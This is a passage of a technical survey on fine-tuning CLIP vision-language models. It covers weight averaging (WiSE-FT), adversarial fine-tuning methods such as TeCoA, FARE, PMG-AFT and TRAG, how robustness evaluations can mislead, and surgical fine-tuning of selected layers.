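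In 2021, WiSE-FT improved accuracy under distribution shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods. It is now mainly used as a baseline, as in the work of Morelli and colleagues and in tests of distillation from a small robust teacher. On ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the four shifted sets that Morelli and colleagues use. Their squared penalty on feature changes scored 1.1 points higher on ImageNet and about the same under shift, although their fine-tuning recipe also did less damage to begin with.

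These experiments all concern natural shifts, so they don't show that averaging helps against an attacker. There is little reason to expect it to help when neither model has learned to resist attacks.

### Why a straight line can beat both ends

If fine-tuning changes only the classifier, the explanation is fairly simple. The classifier multiplies fixed image features g(x) by a weight matrix W, so

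g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

Averaging the weights therefore gives exactly the average of the two models' raw scores. That average can beat both models if they make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. In this invented example, both images show a dog and α is 0.5:

| Image | Original: dog / cat | Fine-tuned: dog / cat | Average: dog / cat |
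|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 27 / 22 | 24 / 25 | 25.5 / 23.5 |
| Photograph | 24 / 25 | 28 / 22 | 26 / 23.5 |

Each model gets one image wrong by a single point and the other right by a wide margin, so the average gets both right.

Wortsman and colleagues found that, in CLIP, the gap between the highest and second-highest score was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and larger for the original under distribution shift. When the two classifiers disagreed, the average matched the original's prediction more often than the fine-tuned classifier's on every shifted dataset except ImageNet-V2.

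Fine-tuning the encoder as well complicates matters, because a network's scores are not a linear function of all its weights. But if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the scores may change almost linearly along the way:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

Substituting θ(α) into this gives (1 − α) · f(θ₀) + α · f(θ₁), which is again the average of the two models' scores.

The approximation fails for two networks trained from separate random starts, and their average does no better than guessing. For example, suppose one network has hidden units h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and outputs h₁ − h₂. Another has learned the same units in the opposite order, h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and outputs h₂ − h₁. Both compute x₁ − x₂. In the averaged network, both hidden units equal (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

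Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, which makes such a reshuffling unlikely. Earlier work had found that two models fine-tuned from the same start usually lie in one region of low error and are joined by a straight path that stays inside it. Wortsman and colleagues saw something similar between the original and the fine-tuned model. At every α, the averaged model was at least as accurate as a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies. At the halfway point, interpolation would give 71.0% under shift, but the averaged model scored 76.9%. One conjecture is that points between the two models lie nearer the centre of the low-error region, but Wortsman and colleagues left the exact explanation open.

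### Two peaks, and a different mix for each image

Accuracy on the tuning distribution and accuracy on shifted data peak at different values of α. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) argue in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* that averaging therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between the two. On ViT-B/16, they report that the mix with the best accuracy under shift loses 3.6 points on ImageNet, and the mix with the best ImageNet accuracy loses 1.6 points under shift.

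These two figures come from averaging the models' output probabilities, but the objection also applies to averaging weights. In their weight-averaging results, ImageNet accuracy peaks at α = 0.7 to 0.8, and accuracy under shift peaks at 0.4. Moving from 0.7 to 0.4 gains 2.9 points under shift and loses 2.0 on ImageNet. For the larger ViT-L/14, choosing the α that is best for one measure loses only about 1.4 points on the other.

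Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed α with a separate weight for each image:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the original gets wrong, and store their features from the fine-tuned model.
2. For a new image x, measure the distance d(x) from its features to this set. They use the k-th nearest stored image, with k equal to 0.1% of the set, so that one mislabelled neighbour does not decide the matter.
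3. Turn the distance into a weight and average the two models' probabilities:

ω(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((d(x) − a)/b))

p(y|x) = ω(x) · p_tuned(y|x) + (1 − ω(x)) · p_original(y|x)

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model has a weight of 0.82 for an image at distance 0.6 and 0.46 for one at distance 1.6. The nearest test images were mostly fine-grained species such as newts and butterflies, which the original model often confuses. The farthest were tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Even for these, the two models have about equal weight. Using a detector of unfamiliar images to switch completely from one model to the other worked less well, reaching at most 58.4% accuracy under shift.

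The justification is a standard result about combining noisy estimates. If the two models' errors are independent, the combination with the least variance gives the fine-tuned model a weight of V_original / (V_original + V_tuned), where V is the variance of each model's error on that kind of image. The errors can't be fully independent, since one model was fine-tuned from the other. Zhu and colleagues also derived a version for correlated errors and found that the fine-tuned model's best weight still fell as distance grew.

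They took their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from Wortsman and colleagues, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| Output averaging, α chosen on ImageNet | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Weight averaging, α chosen on ImageNet | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.6 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
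| Separate weight for each image | 82.3% | 61.8% |

The per-image method beats weight averaging by 1.2 points under shift if α is chosen on ImageNet validation data, but weight averaging with α = 0.6 matches it. The paper's comparison is fair in that Zhu and colleagues also set a and b without looking at the shifted sets. But validation on ImageNet pushes α towards the fine-tuned model, and the default of 0.5, published three years earlier, needs no shifted data either. That default loses 0.6 points on ImageNet and gains 1.2 under shift. The evidence for the per-image method is slightly better on another benchmark, where models tuned on CIFAR-10 are tested on STL-10, a different collection of similar objects. There the per-image method kept the original model's 98.4%, compared with 97.8% for weight averaging.

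This method also requires storing both models and running them on every image, which doubles storage and inference, and the search for neighbours takes about 1.8 milliseconds per image. For a user who can run only one model, averaging the weights looks like the better choice. Weight averaging also seems to do more than approximate output averaging. In the table, the best weight average reached 63.5% under shift, compared with 61.8% for the best output average.

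### How much averaging can recover

Averaging works best when fine-tuning has not moved the model too far. In *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning*, Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues (2026) tested a much harsher case by fine-tuning both encoders of CLIP ViT-L/14 on satellite images from eight countries. They used federated training, in which each country's images stayed with a separate participant and a server repeatedly combined the participants' weights. The model's micro-averaged precision at labelling land cover rose from 26.2 to 78.3, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.6% to 7.8%.

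They then averaged the original and fine-tuned weights with PAINT, which uses the same formula as WiSE-FT but tests both tasks to pick α. It chooses the α that gives the best score on the new task while lowering the old task's score by at most 1%. After training had converged, adding even a small share of the fine-tuned weights broke that limit. Checkpoints from the middle of training gave a better compromise. Stopping very early did not help, because the model had not yet learned enough about satellite images. A small share of the fine-tuned weights improved both tasks only after sufficient training.

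Lösche and colleagues plot these curves without listing the values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They suggest that the original PAINT experiments had better results because they used shorter training and changed only the image encoder. This explanation is consistent with the linear approximation, which gets worse as the weights move further from their original values. Someone who plans to average should save checkpoints during fine-tuning and try several values of α on each, because the checkpoint with the best score on the new task may be a poor one to average.

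Other recent results are mixed. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a CLIP-type model tuned on 200 bird species scored 71.6 on held-out birds. Averaging with α = 0.5 raised that score to 82.3, recovering much of the lost ability without retraining, and slightly raised the score on the tuning species, from 91.1 to 91.5. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found no such benefit in speech recognition. Errors on the main test rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original, and on a second dataset the averaged model's performance was between that of the original and the fine-tuned model.

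A weak original may also keep averaging from helping. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging improved every fine-tuning method tested on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is already strong. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs where zero-shot CLIP is weak, the same methods did better without averaging. But Wortsman and colleagues had earlier reported that averaging raised a score averaged over species from 39.9 to 46.1 on iWildCam under shift, even though the original scored only 15.5. Evidently, the original's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict whether averaging will help.

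Choosing α afterwards is unnecessary if training keeps the model close to the original. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapts a model for video search. With a loss term that preserved the original model's behaviour, a single training run reached the same compromise as training without that term and then averaging the weights.

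## Adversarial fine-tuning tied to the original model

Averaging the original model's weights with those of an ordinary fine-tuned model is unlikely to stop attacks, so the model has to be trained on adversarial examples. Plain adversarial fine-tuning does this, but CLIP then loses much of its clean accuracy on other datasets, as Xing, Zhao and Sebe showed in their TinyImageNet results. Most later methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the original CLIP alongside the model being trained and penalise differences between the two, though they vary in what they try to keep the same.

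Four methods published by 2024 established this approach. Each trains every weight of the image encoder and leaves the text encoder unchanged. In the formulas below, x is a clean image with label y, and z is an attacked version of it with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε. The image encoder being trained is φ, and its frozen original is φ₀. CLIP's class probabilities with these encoders are p(z) and p₀(z), respectively.

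### TeCoA: matching the text of the true class

Mao and colleagues' TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, is the starting point for the other three. Its loss for one image is

L = max over z of −log p_y(z)

TeCoA is the plain form of adversarial fine-tuning. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, it was based on the idea that standard adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability by breaking the link between images and texts. TeCoA therefore keeps the text embeddings in the loss and pulls each attacked image towards the embedding of the correct text. *TIMA* (2024) measures an attack's effect by a margin, which is the image's similarity to the most confusing wrong text minus its similarity to the correct text. TeCoA trains the model to keep this margin negative.

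This loss does not use the frozen original model, and Schlarmann and colleagues point out two consequences. If the tuning data are ImageNet, the loss involves only 1,000 texts, and nothing in it preserves an image's similarity to other texts. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so training could double the length of an embedding without changing the loss. A system such as LLaVA, which passes CLIP's raw image features to a language model, would then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

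### PMG-AFT: matching the original's predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to TeCoA's loss:

L = CE(y, p(z)) + α · KL( p(z) ‖ p₀(z) ) + β · KL( p(z) ‖ p(x) )

Both weights are 1 in the experiments. The second term is knowledge distillation with the frozen original model as the teacher, except that the student's distribution comes first in the divergence. Teacher and student receive the same attacked image. The attack targets the student but may also fool the teacher, in which case the student learns from a wrong answer. The third term pulls the student's predictions for the attacked and clean images closer together.

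Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and added the terms one at a time:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's term alone | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| Plus the teacher term | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus both terms | 55.7% | 32.0% |

The frozen original restored most of the clean accuracy but did little for robustness. The third term improved robustness but did little for clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried matching features instead of predictions, using Euclidean distance, but got only 38.3% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy. Both are lower than TeCoA's, so they chose to match predictions.

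### FARE: matching the original's embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) suggests that they gave up on features too early. It uses no labels and no text:

L = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here the original model receives the clean image, so the attack never affects the target embedding. In Wang and colleagues' feature test, the original model received the attacked image, which may explain the poor results.

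A classifier or captioning model that uses CLIP's image encoder depends on the image only through its embedding. If the loss L is zero, φ(z) equals φ₀(x) for every permitted z, including z = x, so every such system receives the original embedding of the clean image, whether or not the image has been attacked. If L is small, a system whose output changes by at most K per unit of distance in its input changes its output by at most K·√L.

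For zero-shot classification, Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any text t:

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

The reasoning takes a few lines. Write u for the new embedding and v for the old one. Then

u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ = (u − v)/‖v‖ + u · (1/‖u‖ − 1/‖v‖)

The first term on the right has length ‖u − v‖/‖v‖. The second has length |‖v‖ − ‖u‖|/‖v‖, which is no larger by the triangle inequality. Their sum therefore has length at most 2‖u − v‖/‖v‖. The cosine is a dot product with a text vector of length 1, so it changes by at most the same amount. The same steps work if an attacked image z replaces x on the tuned side.

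In this invented two-dimensional example, the original embedding of a dog photograph is (8, 6), with length 10. The right-hand columns give the cosine with three texts.

| Embedding | FARE loss | "dog" (1, 0) | "cat" (0, 1) | "pet on a rug" (0.96, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, clean image: (8, 6) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.936 |
| Original encoder, attacked: (5, 8) | 13 | 0.530 | 0.848 | 0.746 |
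| FARE encoder, attacked: (7.68, 6.24) | 0.16 | 0.776 | 0.631 | 0.922 |
| Encoder that doubles the length: (16, 12) | 100 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.936 |

In the third row the distance is √0.16 = 0.4, so no cosine can change by more than 2 × 0.4/10 = 0.08. "Dog" led "cat" by 0.20, and that lead can shrink by at most 0.16, so "dog" stays ahead whatever the direction of the attack. The same limit applies to the third text, although neither FARE nor the attacker used it. TeCoA's loss has the same value for the last row as for the original.

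Real models don't get close to this guarantee. CLIP's similarity scores for the leading classes often differ by only a few hundredths. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) scaled all embeddings to length 1 and measured the average squared distance between a FARE-tuned ViT-B/32's embeddings and the original model's clean embeddings. It was 0.161 for clean images and 0.194 for attacked ones. These correspond to distances of about 0.40 and 0.44, enough in principle to change a cosine similarity by 0.4. Much of FARE's accuracy must therefore depend on the embeddings drifting in directions that do little harm, which the theorem does not explain.

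Still, tests supported the claim that FARE preserves other uses of the embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. With the original CLIP, LLaVA's captions for COCO images scored 115.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. FARE reduced this to 109.9 and TeCoA to 98.4. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, the scores were 4.0 for the original, 53.6 for FARE and 44.2 for TeCoA. A harder attack was meant to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a false claim about vaccines. It succeeded in all 150 trials against the original and in none at 2/255 against either tuned encoder.

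### TGA-ZSR: matching where the model looks

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, noticed that an attack often moves CLIP's focus from the object to the background. They made this visible with a map A(x). CLIP's encoder produces features for each patch of the image before pooling them into one vector. Multiplying each patch's features by the text embedding of the true class gives a grid of scores, high where the patch resembles the text. Their method, TGA-ZSR, holds this grid to the one that the original produces for the clean image:

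L = CE(y, p(z)) + a · ‖A(z) − A₀(x)‖ + b · ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

The middle term corrects the map of the attacked image, and the last term keeps the map of the clean image in place. With the first term alone, clean accuracy was 45.0% and accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 29.5%. Adding the middle term raised these to 50.0% and 31.7%, and adding the last term raised them to 56.5% and 42.0%. Oddly, the largest gain in robustness, about 10 points, came from the last term, which uses only clean images. This result still needed checking against a stronger attack.

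### The scores of 2024

Wang et al. and Yu et al. report averages over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, which they used for tuning. Schlarmann et al. average over 13 datasets, none of which was used for tuning.

| Source | Model and tuning data | Attack | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, TinyImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | TeCoA | 47.0% | 10.3% |
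| | | | PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 17.9% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | Two attacks from AutoAttack, 2/255 | TeCoA | 60.0% | 43.6% |
| | | | FARE | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | ViT-B/32, TinyImageNet | 100-step PGD, 1/255 | FARE | 59.9% | 18.3% |
| | | | TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% |

In the last comparison, TGA-ZSR has 23.84 points more robust accuracy than FARE and 3.41 points less clean accuracy. Taken at face value, the two methods balance robust and clean accuracy differently. FARE's loss rewards only closeness to the original model, which favours clean accuracy. TGA-ZSR's loss also rewards correct labels on attacked images, which moves the encoder further from the original.

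Changing the training budget can move a single method along the same trade-off. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's budget from 2/255 to 4/255, its average zero-shot accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.1% on clean images and rose from 20.5% to 32.4% under a 4/255 attack. TeCoA, also trained at 4/255, scored 31.9% under that attack. FARE's half-point lead comes almost entirely from PCAM, the tumour dataset on which guessing gives 50%. Without PCAM, both methods average between 30.9% and 31.0%.

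A pair of scores from one setting cannot show that one method is better than another unless that method does better on both. Yu and colleagues' 23.84 points also depend on the attack they used.

### Why short attacks overstate robustness

PGD can miss perturbations that would fool the model, and too few steps is only one possible cause. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps, but each step was 1/255, as large as the whole perturbation budget. If such an attack starts from the clean image, it can only leave each pixel unchanged or move it one level up or down.

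Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel is shifted by half a level. The attack moves the pixel from 0 to 1, where the loss rises in the other direction, so it moves the pixel back to 0 and repeats this for the remaining 98 steps. AutoAttack's version of PGD shrinks its step, so it would reach the half-level shift.

Three papers tested the same or nearly the same ViT-B/32 models with both kinds of attack at 1/255. The third, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), retrained the older methods on ImageNet and averaged results over 14 other datasets.

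| Source | Method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 steps | Original CLIP | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| | TeCoA | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| | PMG-AFT | 32.0% | 17.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, 100 steps | TeCoA | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| | FARE | 18.3% | 19.8% |
| | PMG-AFT | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| | TGA-ZSR | 42.1% | 30.9% |
| Xing and colleagues, 10 steps | Original CLIP | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| | TeCoA | 33.8% | 32.2% |
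| | PMG-AFT | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| | TGA-ZSR | 37.9% | 0.07% |

TeCoA loses nearly 17 points in the first paper and under 2 in the other two. The first and third papers both used ten steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference. A good attack should bring the undefended model's accuracy close to zero, but Wang and colleagues' PGD left it at 17.4%, so their attack was weak. Readers can apply this check to any paper in the field.

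FARE scores slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in Yu and colleagues' tables. AutoAttack is the stronger attack and shouldn't leave more images correctly classified, so the models or test procedures may have differed between the two tables.

Yu and colleagues set TGA-ZSR's weight b to 0.05 for their main results and to 0.009 for the AutoAttack runs, so the 56.4% clean accuracy and the 30.9% accuracy under AutoAttack come from different models. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR's lead over FARE falls from 23.8 points to 11.1, and its lead over PMG-AFT falls from 9.6 points to 0.1. Yu and colleagues call the improvement under AutoAttack limited.

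TGA-ZSR did far worse when Xing and colleagues retrained it, falling to 0.07%, no better than the undefended model. But Cui, Guan and Zhang also retrained the method on ImageNet and report 37.7% at the same budget. They used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the missing two might explain the difference, as might the choice of b. Relying on TGA-ZSR's robustness seems unwise until someone runs all four attacks on both versions.

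Attacks on larger systems can need even more iterations. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 for the attack that forces LLaVA to output a chosen sentence. With 500, the attack succeeded much less often, and a tester who stopped there would have thought the undefended model safer than it was.

### Softer predictions and weighted embeddings

Two methods from 2026 refine the older designs. The first is a form of distillation, and comes from Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*. It drops the labels and trains the attacked image to match the original's predictions for the clean image:

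L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ(z), with q = softmax(γ · a · s₀(x))

Here s₀(x) contains the original model's cosine similarities, a is CLIP's usual scale, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, softens the target. Setting γ = 1/4 has the same effect on the teacher's predictions as a distillation temperature of 4. The argument for softening is that the original model's confidence comes from clean images and may not suit a model that must classify attacked ones. Unlike PMG-AFT's teacher, AGFT's teacher never receives an attacked image.

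Cui, Guan and Zhang's analysis of drift suggests a further reason why softening may help. Let d be the difference between the new embedding of the attacked image and the old embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length 1. FARE's penalty in this form is ‖d‖², which treats all directions alike. For small d, matching predictions amounts to

KL ≈ (a²/2) · Σ over pairs i < j of pᵢ pⱼ · ((tᵢ − tⱼ)·d)²

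where tᵢ and tⱼ are text embeddings. Drift matters only in directions that separate two of the listed texts, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its probabilities. In the earlier example with raw scores of 27 for dog, 24 for cat and 19 for truck, the dog–cat pair has a weight of 0.045 and the cat–truck pair 0.000015, about 3,000 times less. The original's knowledge of how cats differ from trucks gets almost no protection from this image. At a temperature of 4, the weights are 0.183 and 0.025, a factor of 7.

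The second method, TRAG, is meant to protect meaningful directions without depending on a list of candidate classes. Its loss is TeCoA's plus λ · dᵀMₓd, where the matrix Mₓ sets the penalty for drift in each direction. Cui, Guan and Zhang build Mₓ by calculating how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name would move if the embeddings of its words changed slightly. The directions in which the text embedding moves most get the largest penalty. For a given image, they combine the matrices of all 1,000 names, giving more weight to names that match the image well according to the original CLIP.

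If the penalty multiplies squared drift by hypothetical weights of 1.6 and 0.4 in two dimensions, a drift of 0.3 adds 0.144 in the first dimension and 0.036 in the second. With equal weights of 1, it would add 0.09 in either.

### All six methods under the same attack

Cui, Guan and Zhang retrained the older methods on ImageNet, each with its own published settings, and tested them with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Their attack combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, each run for 20 iterations. Their averages include ImageNet, but the figures below cover only the other 15 datasets. All the figures are for ViT-B/32.

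| Method | What it holds to the original | Clean | Robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 65.9% | 0.4% | |
| TeCoA | Nothing | 48.8% | 26.5% | 4.1 hours |
| PMG-AFT | Predictions | 53.6% | 32.0% | 6.2 hours |
| FARE | Embedding | 57.1% | 29.7% | 3.0 hours |
| TGA-ZSR | Attention maps | 51.4% | 28.7% | 7.4 hours |
| AGFT | Softened predictions | 56.1% | 33.7% | 4.6 hours |
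| TRAG | Embedding, weighted by direction | 58.8% | 34.7% | 4.1 hours |

There is no longer a trade-off between FARE and TGA-ZSR, because FARE is ahead by 5.7 points on clean images and 1.0 under attack. FARE also leads on both measures at 1/255, the budget used in the 2024 comparison, with 61.9% clean and 38.7% robust accuracy against 58.4% and 37.7% for TGA-ZSR (these averages include ImageNet).

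FARE's robust accuracy at 1/255 is about 20% in the papers by Yu and colleagues and by Xing and colleagues, roughly half of what Cui, Guan and Zhang found. Differences in training are a likely reason. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each training image with ten steps of PGD. Xing and colleagues used two steps, as did Yu and colleagues, who also trained on the much smaller TinyImageNet.

TeCoA seems to have been at a similar disadvantage. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues trained for ten epochs with two-step attacks, does better with FARE's recipe of two epochs and ten-step attacks. It also reports that TGA-ZSR's settings, chosen for 100,000 small images, work less well on ImageNet. Methods tend to perform best in the set-up their inventors tuned, so the 23.84 points probably reflect the training recipe as much as the method itself.

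TRAG leads on both clean and robust accuracy, though the comparison was run by the researchers who developed it. Leaving out ImageNet reduces its lead over FARE on clean images from 2.5 points to 1.7, and its lead over AGFT under attack from 1.5 to 1.0. TRAG also leads FARE on the larger ViT-L/14, with 70.8% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy compared with 69.1% and 45.0% (ImageNet included).

Adding a label loss to the embedding penalty, along with training for longer, accounts for about 5 of the 6 points of robust accuracy that TRAG gains over FARE. On the same 16 datasets, FARE has 57.1% clean and 29.3% robust accuracy, and TRAG has 59.6% and 35.1%. When Cui, Guan and Zhang replaced TRAG's matrix with one that weights all directions equally, and kept the label loss and the rest of the training, they still got 58.7% and 34.4%.

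The same experiment revises Wang and colleagues' conclusion about features. When the model's predictions, rather than its embeddings, were kept close to the original model's, clean accuracy dropped to 54.8% and robust accuracy was 34.9%. Compared with this, keeping the embeddings close raised clean accuracy by almost 4 points here and lowered robust accuracy by half a point.

All of the methods lose considerable accuracy at large perturbation budgets. At 4/255, TRAG averages 54.6% clean and 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 49.0% and 21.4% for AGFT and 47.7% and 17.9% for FARE.

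Distance from the original model is also a poor way to compare different methods, even though it predicted forgetting well within Xia's runs. FARE's embeddings of attacked images drift the least, with a squared distance of 0.194, compared with 0.271 for TRAG and 0.613 for AGFT. Yet under attack FARE retains 39.7% of the original's correct predictions, while TRAG retains 46.3% and AGFT 45.0%.

AGFT's drift hurts its performance when the encoder is used in other systems. Cui, Guan and Zhang repeated the LLaVA test with ViT-L/14 encoders. AGFT's captions for COCO scored 102.9 on clean images and 38.4 under the stronger of two attacks, compared with 115.7 and 70.1 for FARE and 116.2 and 73.5 for TRAG. PMG-AFT, the other method that matches predictions, did slightly worse than AGFT. The formula would lead one to expect these results, since predictions over a list of class names don't reflect the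 length of an embedding or directions that no pair of names separates. Matching predictions may be enough for a classifier alone, but preserving the embedding is the better choice for an encoder that will be used in other systems.

### Tuning that imitates pretraining

Xing and colleagues question the tuning data instead. CLIP learned from web captions, while ImageNet tuning pairs every image of a class with the same short sentence. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training on attacked images. It uses a million image-text pairs from a public web collection and trains the image encoder, in batches of 256, to match each attacked image with its own caption rather than the other 255. The attack changes all the images in a batch together to raise this contrastive loss. The full version adds two penalties, one on predictions, as in PMG-AFT, and one on embeddings. Each compares the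 model's output for the attacked image with the frozen original model's output and with its own output for the clean image.

On 14 datasets that played no part in the tuning, with AutoAttack at 1/255 and ViT-B/32, the results were:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, on ImageNet | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT, on ImageNet | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP without penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
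| AdvFLYP, prediction penalty only | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP, embedding penalty only | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Once more, the embedding penalty helps mainly on clean images and the prediction penalty mainly under attack.

The contrastive loss does not explain the improvement by itself. When Xing and colleagues applied it to ImageNet with ordinary class descriptions, robust accuracy was 31.2%, a point below TeCoA. Machine-written captions for the ImageNet pictures helped, but less than the web data did. Yu and colleagues had earlier found that, on TinyImageNet, CLIP's contrastive loss was slightly more robust than TeCoA under AutoAttack (28.3% against 26.6%) and slightly less accurate on clean images.

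Web data may not be enough on its own either. Cui, Guan and Zhang trained AdvFLYP and the other methods on the same web-caption collection, CC3M, using ViT-B/16 and a budget of 2/255. AdvFLYP averaged 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy on 16 datasets, compared with 55.5% and 32.5% for PMG-AFT and 59.4% and 30.1% for FARE. Most of the older methods also did no better with CC3M than with ImageNet, though the average includes ImageNet and two closely related datasets, which favours ImageNet tuning. Xing and colleagues report that AdvFLYP improves steadily with more web pairs, so it would probably do better with more pairs than either group has tried.

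They also tested whether imitating pretraining should include training the text encoder. Training both encoders lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. They argue that because only the images are attacked, the texts work best as fixed targets.

These defences are much weaker against an attacker who can edit the text. Cui, Guan and Zhang tested the CC3M-tuned models on Flickr30k, where the task is to find the right caption for a photograph. FARE's average of the top-1 and top-10 success rates falls from 87.8% on unaltered inputs to 53.2% under BERT-Attack, which changes words in the captions but not the images. The average for TRAG, the best of the eight methods in that test, falls from 89.2% to 54.2%.

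## Updating only a small part of the model

The adversarial fine-tuning methods above train every weight of CLIP's image encoder. A partial update can instead train a few of the encoder's layers, add small matrices to its weights, or learn a few extra input tokens. Test-time defences change only the image and leave every parameter fixed. The usual hope is that changing fewer parameters will preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining.

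### Training only some layers

The most common partial update trains the last few layers, on the assumption that the early ones hold general features worth keeping. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested that assumption. They trained a model on a large source dataset, then tuned one block of layers on a small labelled sample of shifted data and froze the rest. With θ₁, …, θₙ as the parameters of the n layers and S as the chosen subset, surgical fine-tuning solves

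min over θᵢ with i in S of L_target(θ₁, …, θₙ)

The best block to tune depended on the kind of shift. Tuning only the first block worked best for corrupted images, and it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3% on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions. A middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but their members changed, for example when "vegetables" covered different vegetables. The last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels changed.

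To see why, suppose a model computes v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and pretraining has left it with v = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. The tuning data contain a single example, in which the input (1, 0) now has the target 4 instead of 2. The right output for (0, 1) is still 2 if a faulty sensor is recording x₁ at half its true size, but it is 4 if all targets have doubled.

| Part tuned | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
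|---|---|---|
| First layer (b₁, b₂) | 4 | 2 |
| Both layers | 4 | 2.40 |
| Last layer (v) | 4 | 4 |

Tuning the first layer, the last layer, or both fits the data. Tuning the first layer is right if the sensor is at fault, and tuning the last is right if the targets have doubled. Full fine-tuning is wrong in both cases because it splits the change between the layers. Choosing a layer therefore means guessing what has changed. Lee and colleagues prove a result similar to the first case for two-layer networks, where tuning the first layer reaches zero error and full fine-tuning overfits.

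Two of the experiments used CLIP ViT-B/16, one on Camelyon17, which contains medical images from different hospitals, and one on FMoW, which contains satellite images from different regions and years. The figures are accuracy on the shifted data, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Part tuned | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 86.2% |
| Everything | 38.9% (0.5) | 92.3% (1.7) |
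| Embedding layer | 36.0% (0.1) | 95.6% (0.4) |
| First three blocks | 39.8% (1.0) | 92.5% (0.5) |
| Last three blocks | 44.9% (2.6) | 87.5% (4.1) |
| Last layer | 36.9% (5.5) | 90.1% (1.5) |

Tuning the wrong layers can lose most of the benefit. On Camelyon17, where the hospitals' lighting differs, tuning the last three blocks barely improved on not tuning at all. Picking the best of several options after a few noisy runs also somewhat overstates how well the method works. Lee and colleagues tried choosing layers automatically by gradient size, which still beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. On the corrupted CIFAR images, the advantage of partial tuning over full fine-tuning shrank as the tuning data grew.

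Freezing layers mattered most when there were no labels. In one test, a network adapted to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its predictions more confident and consistent across altered copies of each image. Accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation. Updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%, while updating the whole network reduced it to 1.8%.

These experiments measure accuracy on the new data, so they don't show how much of CLIP's other ability survived. They also involve no attacker.

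### Low-rank additions to the weights

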